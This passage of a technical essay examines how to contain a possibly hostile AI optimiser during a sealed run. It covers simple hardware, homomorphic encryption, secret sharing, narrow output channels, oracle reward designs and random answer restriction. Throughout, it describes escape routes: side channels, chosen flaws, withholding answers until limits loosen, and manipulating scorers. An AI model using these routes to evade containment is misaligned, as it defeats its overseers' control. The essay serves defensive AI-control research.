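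Suppose that a fraction p of valid designs contains a useful flaw, and that the random requirements leave n valid designs that are effectively a random sample. The chance that at least one of them is flawed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

If p is one in a billion and n is 1,000, the chance of getting a flawed design is at most one in a million, even if the designer always picks a flawed design when one is available. If p is one in ten and n is 20, the chance with such a designer is about 88%. The argument therefore depends on whether p counts only elaborate planted flaws or every weakness an optimiser could exploit. Ordinary weaknesses are common in software, and a designer may only need to choose the less secure of two respectable components.

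The calculation also assumes that the remaining designs resemble a random sample. A capable designer may find a flaw compatible with almost any requirement, in which case randomisation achieves little. Choosing at random among valid designs gives a limit only if operators can justify both p and the sampling. With the informal requirements people could impose today, it would only cause a delay.

### A fixed machine with no spare parts

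The alternative is to build a much simpler processor that implements the interpreter's specification directly in its circuits and does nothing else. It would have no radio, no debugging port, no management controller, and no firmware or microcode to update. Its only connections would be for power, for loading the program and for the permitted output.

Such a processor could also omit caches and branch prediction. If every instruction takes the same number of clock cycles, the running time depends only on the number of steps, and there is no hidden state to flush. Static memory, which is made from the same kind of circuits as the processor, avoids Rowhammer but takes up a lot of space, so a large chip can hold only a few hundred megabytes.

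Simple chips are much slower than complex ones. A current data-centre accelerator can do very roughly 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations a second. A simple core running at 100 MHz that does one multiplication and one addition per cycle does 2 × 10⁸. Adding a grid of identical multipliers makes a simple chip much faster for neural networks without adding much to the design that inspectors have to understand.

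| Machine | Peak operations per second | Time to do one accelerator-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Current accelerator | 10¹⁶ | 1 hour |
| Simple core | 2 × 10⁸ | about 5,700 years |
| Core with a 64 × 64 grid | 8 × 10¹¹ | about 1.4 years |
| Core with a 256 × 256 grid | 1.3 × 10¹³ | about 32 days |

These are peak rates, and memory may limit the machine more. A language model with 7 billion one-byte weights would not fit in static memory on one chip. If the machine read the weights from ordinary memory at 6.4 gigabytes a second, it would produce about one token every 1.1 seconds, or 330,000 tokens in 100 hours, and it would be exposed to Rowhammer again. For a search program that can't use the grid, a modern processor core is a fairer comparison. At 5 GHz and four instructions per cycle, the modern core would be about 200 times faster than the simple core.

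The minimal machine limits escape through software, firmware or unused devices, because even a more intelligent optimiser cannot use a component that isn't there. This assumes that the finished chip matches a design that people have read and verified, and that its memory resists faults that a program can induce. Operators would have to check the design before manufacture, since they could not patch the chip afterwards.

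## Running the program encrypted

Even a minimal chip has emissions that depend on the data it processes, and in an ordinary run the optimiser influences that data. With encrypted execution, the host processes only scrambled data. It still radiates, but its emissions depend on numbers that look random to anyone without the key, whatever the optimiser is doing.

Most people who want encrypted execution want privacy, for example so that a cloud company can process medical records without reading them. The operators of a sealed run may already know the program, but they want to keep anything outside from detecting the optimiser's activity and responding to it.

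### Calculating without the key

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without having the key that decrypts them. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, describes a simple version that encrypts one bit at a time. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the user picks a small random number m′, even if m is 0 and odd if m is 1, and a very large random number q. The encrypted bit, or ciphertext, is

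c = m′ + pq.

Anyone who has p can divide c by p and see whether the remainder is even or odd. The known ways of finding p from a collection of ciphertexts take exponential time.

Suppose p = 101. Then 710 = 3 + 101 × 7 encrypts 1, because 3 is odd, and 509 = 4 + 101 × 5 encrypts 0, because 4 is even. Their sum, 1,219, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by p, so it encrypts 1. Their product, 361,390, leaves a remainder of 12, so it encrypts 0. Adding ciphertexts therefore performs XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and multiplying them performs AND, which gives 1 when both are. Programmers can express any computation with a fixed number of steps as a circuit of these two operations, so a machine can run the computation on ciphertexts without p.

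The remainders, which cryptographers call noise, grow with each operation. If the machine multiplies the last result by 710 twice more, the noise becomes 12 × 3 × 3 = 108. That exceeds 101, so division leaves 7 and the ciphertext decrypts to 1 instead of 0. Gentry's remedy is bootstrapping. The machine receives an encrypted copy of the key and runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation, which produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise. The machine never has the key or the bit in readable form, and it can then continue for as long as necessary.

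### Christiano's cryptographic box

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed containing a dangerous AI by running it encrypted. In its example, the operators have the design of a self-improving AI called Hal, which is probably dangerous but clever enough to design a safe AI. They also have a program, the arbiter, that can certify that an AI is safe. The scheme uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt.

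1. The operators encrypt Hal's program and data with the public key.
2. A machine isolated from the private key runs the program for a fixed time. Anything Hal outputs is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy Hal and run the arbiter on the encrypted output. Its verdict is one encrypted bit.
4. They decrypt that bit and nothing else. If the verdict is no, they stop.
5. If it is yes, they run the approved AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only the message it produces.

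Christiano later added that the scheme suits any problem whose answer a program can verify. The last step is then just to decrypt the approved answer. Nobody reads rejected answers, so they cannot persuade anyone.

One commenter pointed out that the private key can also decrypt rejected answers, and that operators might get curious. Christiano thought cryptographers could devise a restricted key that decrypts only approved outputs, so operators could destroy the original. He did not have such a key in 2010. He later mentioned credible proposals for indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works while letting people run it. Obfuscation would suit the purpose better, but he expected it to be even slower.

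### The argument from a broken cipher

The case for the box is a proof by contradiction. Cryptographers require a cipher to be semantically secure, which means that no feasible procedure can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, even if the attacker chose both messages. Suppose an encrypted optimiser could detectably affect the world. An attacker could then encrypt either the optimiser or a harmless program of the same length, run it, and look for the effect. This would distinguish the two ciphertexts, so the cipher would not be secure.

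The conclusion is a weaker form of noninterference. Write Enc(x) for the encryption of x, the contents of the seal, and V for the outside view before anyone decrypts anything. For every feasible test A and any x and x′ of equal length,

|Pr[A(V(Enc(x))) = 1] − Pr[A(V(Enc(x′))) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tiny number. Unlike under full noninterference, the two views may differ, as long as nobody could feasibly notice.

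Ciphers are often designed so that breaking them takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, operations. An accelerator performing 10¹⁶ operations a second would do 3.6 × 10²¹ in 100 hours. If the chance of success is proportional to the work done, the accelerator would have about one chance in 10¹⁷ of breaking the cipher in that time.

The argument covers heat, radio waves and power draw without listing them, because the host, the room and the observer all count as parts of the test. Encryption also removes several problems that ordinary hardware has. When a commenter suggested that an AI could send Morse code by alternating long computations with pauses, Christiano replied that an encrypted computation cannot pause. The host evaluates the same gates in the same order whatever the data, and Gentry notes that the circuit fixes the length of the output in advance. The optimiser also cannot choose bit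 patterns that provoke Rowhammer or a rare chip fault, because it does not know the random numbers used in the encryption.

A faulty host can still return a wrong answer, so the operators need to compare several copies of the run. If every copy starts from the same ciphertexts and evaluates them deterministically, hashes of the intermediate states should match. The operators can compare these hashes more openly than in an unencrypted run, because the hashes reveal nothing useful to an observer with a feasible amount of computing power.

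Another commenter trusted a simple access control more than cryptography, because programmers often make mistakes implementing ciphers and few people would review a tool built for this one purpose. Christiano answered that if his assumptions were right, the AI would have no opportunity to outthink him. The objection is strongest for the code that generates keys, encrypts and decrypts, where a mistake could expose everything. A bug in the code that evaluates the circuit can spoil the answer but cannot make the data readable, because that code never has the key.

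Encryption also doesn't prevent an AI from influencing its operators without sending a signal. One participant imagined an AI that creates humanlike people inside the box. An operator who expected this would hesitate to switch it off, even without receiving any message. Christiano thought that running the AI in the box was no worse in this respect than having its code. The operators can also fix the stopping time in advance, so that they don't have to decide when to switch it off.

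### Certifying a mind supplied by an enemy

Yudkowsky objected to the arbiter, arguing that the scheme would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and verify a finished mind that it gave them, but could not build a safe AI directly. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proof techniques he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI repeatedly modified itself from a modest beginning. Verifying a mind that an enemy had designed would take much stronger techniques.

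Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to build a safe AI before a hostile one, so they might need the box anyway. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would only need a formal language for stating what a safe AI is, though he conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. The arbiter would also have to produce no false positives, because the superintelligence would be searching for the cases it gets wrong.

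The objection seems right about the original use, and Christiano called the safety test the scheme's weak point. The objection does not affect the quarantine, which works equally well when the operators want a factorisation or a proof of a stated theorem. Christiano has since said that the cryptography is fine but that he no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

### The cost of homomorphic encryption

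In 2010 Christiano guessed that one processor instruction would take about 300 homomorphic operations, and that with dedicated hardware an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower. He hoped researchers who took up the problem could reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

A more recent estimate in the debate over cryptographic boxes is that a program runs 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower when encrypted. But an example offered in support of that range implies a slowdown of about nine billion times, if multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes nine seconds and an ordinary processor needs about a nanosecond.

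Recent results for neural networks fall within this range. THOR, a system published in 2025, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT-base, a language model with roughly 110 million weights. The same GPU needs a few milliseconds without encryption, so encryption makes the computation more than 100,000 times slower. THOR encrypts the user's text but leaves the weights readable. If the weights are the untrusted optimiser, the operators have to encrypt them too, which makes each multiplication take more computation.

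Special chips may reduce the overhead. In February 2026 Intel presented Heracles, which performs basic encrypted operations roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast as one of the company's server processors performs the same encrypted operations. GPUs are already a hundred or more times as fast as server processors at this work, so Heracles may be only tens of times as fast as a GPU. A gain of that size would reduce the overhead in the THOR result to the thousands, towards the lower end of the estimate.

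Encryption slows general-purpose programs more than neural networks. An ordinary program reads only the memory location it needs, but an encrypted program must not reveal which location that is. Gentry explains that the evaluation has to access all the data, because skipping half of it would reveal that the skipped half was irrelevant. A commenter on Christiano's post calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory might run at least 500 million times slower for this reason alone. A neural network mostly avoids this problem because it uses all its weights in a fixed order anyway.

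The estimate of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times comes with a formula for the running time,

λ⁴ · 2^L,

where λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and L is the circuit's depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. If this were right, no hardware could run a deep computation. A circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates would take a number of steps with more than 300 digits.

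Gentry's bound is very different. If S is the number of gates in the circuit, the evaluation takes at most

S · g(λ)

steps, where g is a polynomial that does not depend on the circuit. The example has a million gates. If each takes 10 milliseconds including bootstrapping, the whole evaluation takes about 2.8 hours.

The exponential term probably comes from noise. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds together the bit lengths of their noise, so without bootstrapping the bit length can double at every layer and reach 2^L times its original value after L layers. Bootstrapping is designed to prevent this. Depth still matters because the machine must finish each layer before starting the next, but with bootstrapping the running time grows in proportion to the number of layers.

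Ciphertexts of polynomial size can still be enormous. In Gentry's example settings for the integer scheme, q is about λ⁵ bits long, so with λ = 100 a single encrypted bit takes up about 10 billion bits. Later schemes pack many values into one much smaller ciphertext.

The overhead determines how much work a sealed run can do in 100 hours.

| Overhead | Equivalent unencrypted computing time |
|---|---|
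| 3 times | 33 hours |
| 1,000 times | 6 minutes |
| 100,000 times | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.36 seconds |
| 2 billion times | 0.18 milliseconds |

In the discussion *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, one participant doubts that AI developers would accept even a tenfold overhead, and thinks ordinary protection against side channels is more promising. That is probably right for a company serving customers, but the operators of a single sealed run can accept a far larger overhead if their question needs only a few seconds of computing.

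### Splitting the program among three machines

Homomorphic encryption gives one machine all the information and relies on a hard mathematical problem to keep it unreadable. In July 2026 Lysandre Terrisse proposed instead using secure multi-party computation, which divides every piece of data among several machines so that no single machine's share reveals anything about the data, even with unlimited computing power. Two groups of cryptographers independently invented the technique in the 1980s.

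Terrisse had first looked for this kind of security in Min Liang's quantum version of homomorphic encryption, but he found a flaw, which he explains in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. One basic quantum operation flips a target bit only if a control bit is 1. In Liang's scheme, the ciphertext changed only when the flip happened, so the machine doing the computation could read the control bit. Terrisse's repair covers some quantum operations, but not enough to run every program.

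Secret sharing uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. This example uses arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. To share the number 3, the operators pick a random slope, say 5, and form the line 3 + 5x. Machine 1 receives the value at x = 1, which is 8, or 1 modulo 7. Machines 2 and 3 receive 6 and 4. Machine 1's share could belong to any secret from 0 to 6, because each secret would produce that share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely.

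The operators share 2 in the same way with the line 2 + 4x, which gives 6, 3 and 0. To add the secrets, each machine adds its own two shares:

1 + 6 = 0,  6 + 3 = 2,  4 + 0 = 4  (modulo 7).

These points lie on the line 5 + 2x, and the machines did not need to communicate to find them. Any two of the points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is 5, which is 3 + 2.

Multiplication is harder. If each machine multiplies its shares, the results are 6, 4 and 0, which lie on (3 + 5x)(2 + 4x), or 6 + x + 6x² modulo 7. The value at x = 0 is the right product, 6, but the curve is now a parabola, so it takes three points to determine. Another multiplication would require more points, so the machines have to replace the parabola with a line before they continue.

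They do this with a random mask, the sum of random numbers contributed by each machine. No machine knows the sum. The machines share the mask twice, once on a parabola and once on a line. Suppose the mask is 4, shared on the parabola 4 + 3x + 5x² and the line 4 + 2x. Each machine adds its parabola share to its product and publishes the result. The published points lie on a parabola that equals 3 at x = 0, which is the product 6 plus the mask 4, modulo 7. Because the mask is random, the machines learn nothing about the product from this number. Each machine then subtracts its line share from 3 to get its new share.

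| Values modulo 7 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Shares of 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Products of the shares | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Mask on a parabola | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Published: product plus mask | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Mask on a line | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| New shares: 3 minus the line mask | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 6 + 5x, so the machines can use them in the next operation. In a suitable number system with at least four elements, addition and multiplication perform XOR and AND on bits, so the three machines can evaluate any circuit. Two machines are not enough, because they can compute XOR this way but not AND.

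### How much slower sharing is

Terrisse demonstrated the method on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules and can in principle carry out any computation. One step of a large pattern took about a second, three times as long as without the method. A comment under Christiano's post describes the method as orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption.

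The factor of three applies to a Python program in which all three "machines" are lists in the memory of one computer, so messages between them take almost no time. Terrisse recommends keeping real machines at least a kilometre apart, which light takes 3.3 microseconds to cover. The machines can prepare the random masks in advance, but they must still exchange one set of messages for every layer of AND gates.

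This delay accounts for most of the running time of a program that does one thing at a time. Suppose the program executes a billion instructions in sequence and each takes ten layers of AND gates. The messages alone take 33,000 seconds, or about nine hours. A processor core doing 20 billion instructions a second would finish in 0.05 seconds, so the encrypted run is about 660,000 times slower. The delay is much smaller for parallel work, since the machines can send all of a layer's messages together. For a neural network that needed 10,000 layers of AND gates per token, the delay would be only 33 milliseconds per token, though the volume of data might then become the bottleneck. Like homomorphic encryption, the method also has to hide which memory locations a program uses.

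### Two shares in one place

The data on each machine has the same probability distribution whatever the program is. Terrisse infers that a dangerous program could not make one of the computers blow up, because the explosion would reveal something about the program. This is correct for one machine considered alone, so no optimiser, however intelligent, can make machine 1 overheat, miscalculate or transmit more often than it otherwise would.

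The guarantee does not hold against someone who sees the data from two machines. Anyone who has the shares 1 and 6 can draw the line through them and recover the 3. If two operators pool their data, or an intruder controls two machines, they can follow the entire computation. Some of it could also leak through a sensor that picks up emissions from two machines, or through a power line or cooling system that the machines share. The outside view includes all three machines, so secret sharing alone does not give noninterference.

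Combining two faint signals is much harder than reading one, especially if the machines keep replacing their shares with fresh random ones. Separating the machines therefore makes shielding more effective but does not replace it. Terrisse wants each machine air-gapped from other networks, in its own metal cage at its own secure site, with a single protected wire between each pair of sites. Those wires carry shares too, and someone who tapped enough wires could reconstruct the data. One-time keys like those on the wartime teletype tapes would protect the messages, but the keys would have to be as long as the messages.

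Using more machines lets the system tolerate more leaks. If the operators use curves of degree t, any t machines can pool their shares without revealing anything, and multiplication needs 2t + 1 machines. Five machines therefore protect against leaks from any two, and seven against leaks from any three.

All this assumes that every machine follows the protocol. In the three-machine version, a single altered share can change the answer without anyone noticing. The classic protocols that tolerate one misbehaving machine need at least four machines.

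### Before the run and after it

Somebody has to hold the program in readable form to encrypt it or split it into shares. At that point the optimiser is only stored data, and in a counterfactual evaluation it may not exist yet, because the person in the hypothetical still has to write it. The larger danger is that encrypting or splitting the program reveals the key or the random slopes. The 131-B2 mixer leaked when it combined the message with the key. The operators should therefore prepare the run on a separate, shielded machine.

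Once the operators decrypt the answer or combine its shares, neither method protects them from its contents. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the follow-up to Christiano's post, compares the AI to a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter. Encryption secures the bottle, but the operators still have to design the filter. Anyone who holds the private key or enough of the shares can also bypass the filter, unless something like a one-time program, which stops working after one use, prevents it.

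### Grading encrypted execution

Homomorphic encryption limits what the host reveals, provided that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as they seem. The limit also assumes circular security, which means that it is safe to give the host a copy of the key encrypted under that same key. Gentry writes that this is usually difficult to prove. The operators can avoid the assumption by using a chain of different keys, but the chain grows with the circuit's depth. The code that generates keys and encrypts the program must also be correct.

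More intelligence inside the seal does not make these conditions false. If the optimiser discovered a fast way to solve lattice problems, it could not apply it to its own host, because it has no access to the ciphertexts. Somebody or something outside would have to do that, and an outsider could also make the discovery independently. One researcher, Chen, thought he had found an attack that used a quantum computer. Schneier, in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, reports that reviewers found a fatal mistake in the ninth step, and asks readers to imagine the situation if they had missed it. A later attack would work on any ciphertexts still kept, so the operators should erase them after the run.

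Schneier recommends combining several algorithms so that security depends on the strongest. For a sealed run, this could mean running one homomorphic scheme inside another, but two 100,000-fold overheads would multiply to 10 billion-fold. A participant in the *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* discussion calls a security proof that needs no unproven assumptions "wildly out of reach" and more ambitious than settling whether P equals NP.

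Secret sharing limits what any one machine reveals, provided that the random numbers are truly random and the machines follow the protocol. It also limits what the whole run reveals, as long as no person or device receives usable information from two machines at once. The optimiser cannot make a machine open a route for such a leak, because no single machine's behaviour depends on what the optimiser does. But it can use a route that already exists, such as a shared power supply.

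## Making the output narrow and auditing it

Encryption hides everything about a run except its answer. Operators can limit the answer's effects only by deciding beforehand how many different answers the run may give and what a program must verify before a person reads one.

### Counting every outcome

The table counts the output bits of a run that has 24 hours to answer a yes/no question.

| What an observer can tell apart | Outcomes | Output bits |
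|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" | 2 | 1 |
| "Yes", "no" and a refusal | 3 | 1.6 |
| "Yes", "no", a refusal and a crash | 4 | 2 |
| Those four, and the second in which the run ended | 345,600 | 18.4 |
| Those four, and the millisecond in which the run ended | 345.6 million | 28.4 |

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a finishing time visible to the second adds log₂ 86,400, or about 16.4 bits, to a one-bit answer. Rounding the time to the minute still leaves 10.5 bits. Releasing a message at a fixed time, whether or not the run has finished, removes all the bits that the timing adds.

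Error reports add outcomes too. If the host displays one of 256 error codes after a crash, the crash counts as 256 outcomes instead of one. Reporting every failure as "no" avoids this, but "no" may then mean either a negative answer or a failure. Operators who need to tell these apart have to accept three outcomes.

### A port for one short message

The port can be a small trusted circuit, called the output gate, connected to a one-way link. At the release time, the gate copies a fixed number of bits from an agreed place in the host's memory and sends them over the link. It has its own clock and power supply, so it sends a message of the same length even if the host has crashed.

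The link, called a data diode, consists of a light source inside the shielded room, a glass fibre through the wall, and a light detector outside. No software at either end can send anything back, because the room has no detector inside and no light source outside. Ordinary network connections don't work over the link because they require the receiver to acknowledge what it gets. The gate therefore sends the message several times, and the receiver takes the majority value of each bit. An acknowledgement would also be an input from outside, which a deterministic run must not have.

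The light could carry extra information in its brightness or the spacing of its pulses. The gate should therefore time the pulses by its own clock and drive the light from a regulated supply, and the receiver should record only the 0s and 1s and discard the raw signal. If the message has k bits, the optimiser can then produce at most 2^k different messages, however intelligent it is. This limit assumes that the gate works as designed, but a timer, a counter and a few registers are simple enough for people to check completely.

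### How much harm a few bits can select

Suppose the operators would accept any of a large number of answers, such as any design that passes their tests, and a fraction p of these is harmful. If chance draws 2^k acceptable answers and the optimiser picks one, the probability that it can pick a harmful one is

1 − (1 − p)^(2^k).

This is the formula for AI-written chip designs again, with 2^k answers in place of n designs.

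| Fraction of acceptable answers that is harmful | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000002% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.2% | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

As long as the probability is small, each extra bit doubles it. It approaches certainty soon after 2^k passes 1/p. If p is one in a million, 2^k passes 1/p at about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

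The formula assumes that answers are drawn at random. An optimiser that may write any 1,000-bit answer can choose which one to return. If even one harmful answer passes the tests and the optimiser can find it, the optimiser can return it, however small p is. Operators can prevent this by writing the list of possible answers themselves or by using a random restriction.

### Armstrong's two oracles

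Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) design two oracle AIs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one output would eventually lead to its release.

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of outputs, from which the operators have excluded any dangerous output. In the most extreme version, the list contains just "yes" and "no". One proposal for allowing more general answers is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to measure that length, so a list whose entries people have considered one by one is a better basis for restricting the output.

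The oracle's reward depends on what happens after it answers. If L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward for answer o could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The score can also be a matter of opinion. To find out which research project is most promising, the operators could fund the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

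A list of permitted answers can exclude every route to escape and still let the oracle influence events. For example, investors may buy whichever shares the oracle names, so its answer partly causes the result it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Each question must also be independent of the others, because individually harmless answers can add up to a dangerous message over several runs.

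The other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on the length of its answers. It is meant to remove the oracle's motive for manipulating people. With a small probability, an erasure happens. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the prediction against it. In all other cases the operators switch the oracle off with no reward, and only then read its answer. If F is the quantity in question, o is the prediction, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

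R = I_E · S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to an honest best estimate. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². The expected score after an erasure is then

−variance(F) − (mean(F) − o)²,

which is highest when o equals the mean of F. The prediction can't change F in these cases, because nobody reads it. A manipulative answer can only have an effect when the reward is zero.

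Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do see it, the company makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A small neural network, trained only on erased predictions, learned to predict the undisturbed profits with no error, but its error on the predictions people read did not fall to zero. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when people read the network's prediction of 6.

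An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people do read its prediction would answer 10.5 for the same company, because people reading that prediction would make it true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). Erasure removes the incentive to look for such self-fulfilling predictions, but the answer then describes what would happen if nobody read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after erasing the first oracle's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to want every answer and to ask again after an erasure, perhaps in other words. They also describe two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast takes into account that people will read the other's, and the two can settle only on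 self-fulfilling forecasts. Training can also be slow and expensive, because the oracle learns only from the rare cases in which its answer is erased.

In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) points out that the reward depends only on the answer, not on how the oracle arrives at it, so side channels stay open. SilentCal proposes an AI that is certain its actions affect nothing, so it would see no point in escaping, but labels the idea "Likely wrong, but I don't know how". One risk SilentCal gives is that the AI would notice a physical AI just like itself and do what that AI ought to do to escape.

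The automatic scorer is another weak point. The safety argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate it, and nobody is allowed to look at the answers in the cases where manipulation could happen.

For a sealed run, the main difficulty is that either reward influences an optimiser only if it wants that reward and wants nothing beyond the current question. Nobody has checked what a sealed optimiser wants. Rubi and Johannes think that such short-sightedness might arise by default, but they don't know how to make it more likely. So neither reward rule sets a bound, and at best each is a delay. Whatever the optimiser wants, the list limits the number of answers, and it also limits harm if the operators have judged every entry correctly and respond as they planned.

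### Fischer's random restriction

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes restricting the optimiser's answers at random. The method suits questions with many acceptable answers, where any answer that scores well enough will do. An acceptable answer is dangerous if the optimiser would choose it for some purpose of its own. Fischer argues that dangerous answers are a very small fraction of the acceptable ones, because few answers also serve a second demanding purpose.

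The operators randomly choose a hash function that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. They accept only answers numbered 0, which leaves about one in m. A simple program can check both the score and the number. The proof in *How to safely use an optimizer* gives two bounds:

probability that any dangerous answer remains ≤ |D| / m,

probability that no acceptable answer remains < m / |A|.

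For example, suppose there are 2⁶⁰ acceptable answers, 2²⁰ of them dangerous, and the operators set m to 2⁵⁰. About 1,000 acceptable answers remain. The chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a billion, and the chance that no acceptable answer remains is below one in 1,000. Setting m to 2⁶⁰ leaves about one acceptable answer and reduces the chance that a dangerous one remains to at most one in a trillion. But the run may well have nothing to return, with a probability of about 37% if the hash function behaves completely randomly.

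These bounds agree with the selection arithmetic, where p = |D|/|A| and 2^k = |A|/m, so their product is |D|/m. When only about one answer remains, the optimiser has almost no choice, and the method resembles a quantiliser, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one.

Fischer designed this version to be safe even with an all-powerful optimiser. He suggests that a smaller m might be enough with a weaker one, because a few dangerous answers could remain as long as the optimiser couldn't find them, but this would only delay the danger.

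Choosing m is difficult because it has to be much larger than |D| but smaller than |A|, and nobody knows either number. Fischer suggests estimating |A| from easier problems with known solutions, and expects it to be many orders of magnitude larger than |D|. If the run returns nothing, the operators may be tempted to try a smaller m. One commenter proposed starting with a huge m and lowering it until a proof appeared. Fischer called this quite dangerous, because the optimiser could withhold its answers until the restriction was loose enough to let a dangerous one through. The operators of a sealed run should therefore fix m beforehand and accept that they may get no answer. Fischer regards the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an optimiser.

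### The dispute about one bit

Even if only one acceptable answer remains, the optimiser can still give it or withhold it. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* counted this as one bit per question, and thought that a kilobyte sent this way, which would take about 8,000 questions, might be enough to conquer the world. Fischer agreed, and thought the total could be considerably worse if operators asked too many questions or relaxed the restriction too far. He argued that the scheme would require perfect coordination between different optimisers, and that operators could scrap or retrain any they caught withholding answers. In a single run, a refusal adds only one possible outcome, and the operators can decide beforehand how to respond.

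The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different objection in the comments, that ordinary plans are often already unsafe. In Gwern's example, the operators ask for a plan to cure cancer and get an honest one that passes every inspection. But the plan leaves a database with its default password, outsiders copy the contents, and by the next day the optimiser is on the internet. Gwern argues that there are far more ways to be insecure than secure, so D is not small.

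One bit could then matter a great deal. Gwern imagines the optimiser choosing between two reputable databases, one of which has a history of unsafe default settings. Either choice would look reasonable to an inspector, but the one with unsafe defaults makes a leak far more likely.

Fischer replied that the method is meant to remove deliberate harm. If the optimiser can't select answers for its own purposes, the operators only have to guard against accidents and human attackers, which he considers much easier than guarding against a superintelligent adversary. In the cancer example, they could keep the optimiser's machine off the internet and carry out the plan on another one. He accepted that the method suits only goals that most acceptable answers would achieve without dangerous side effects.

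Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet despite similar advice, and that the incentives acting on humanity amount to a superintelligent adversary. Fischer agreed that his proposal doesn't address this problem, but thought it could still help a developer who was far enough ahead to be careful.

Another commenter pointed out that Gwern's optimiser controls an important bit. Under Fischer's restriction, if two answers are left, the optimiser chooses between two random plans, which may use the same database. Fischer agreed with this too. Suppose half of all acceptable plans are harmful. A single random plan then has a 50% chance of being harmful. Letting the optimiser choose between two random plans raises this to 75%, so most of the risk was there before it chose anything. An optimiser that could choose the database freely could bring the risk close to 100%.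 Gwern is therefore right that a single bit can add a lot of risk when ordinary plans are dangerous, but the random restriction limits how much.

Fischer's method limits deliberate harm if the operators can justify their estimate of |D|. For very ambitious goals, they probably can't. One commenter doubted that D is small for any action large enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, since most such actions involve technology that could also be used to take over the world.

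Fischer's method is also poorly suited to evaluating a counterfactual. It needs a large set of acceptable answers and a program that can recognise them, but the question "What would this person have answered?" has one right answer.

### Checkable answers and canonical form

For some questions, a program can check that an answer is correct. Finding two smaller numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a short program can check each step of a proof that took years to find. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes boxing an AI so that only the checker's verdict comes out and the checker discards the proof. The AI then controls only whether a fact is released, because the question has already determined what that fact is.

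Requiring a checkable answer limits error, because no AI, however intelligent, can make the wrong factors multiply to the right number. On a real machine, this limit holds only if the checker has no bugs. It also applies only when the checker accepts an answer, since a missing proof may mean that the theorem is false, that the AI failed to prove it, or that the AI chose not to.

A reader of the post objected that a one-bit verdict only shows that a problem has a solution, when people usually want the solution itself. But a solution can contain hidden choices. Writing 97 × 89 instead of 89 × 97 conveys one bit, which the operators can remove by asking for the smaller factor first. In a long proof or design, the optimiser can choose names, the order of steps and which of several interchangeable parts to use. Fifty independent choices between two options convey 50 bits, because they allow about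 a quadrillion versions of what looks like the same answer.

A formatting program can standardise names and order, but it can't choose between two proofs that use different ideas. The post suggests asking for a canonical form, defined as the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions. Only one answer fits this definition, so the optimiser has nothing to choose.

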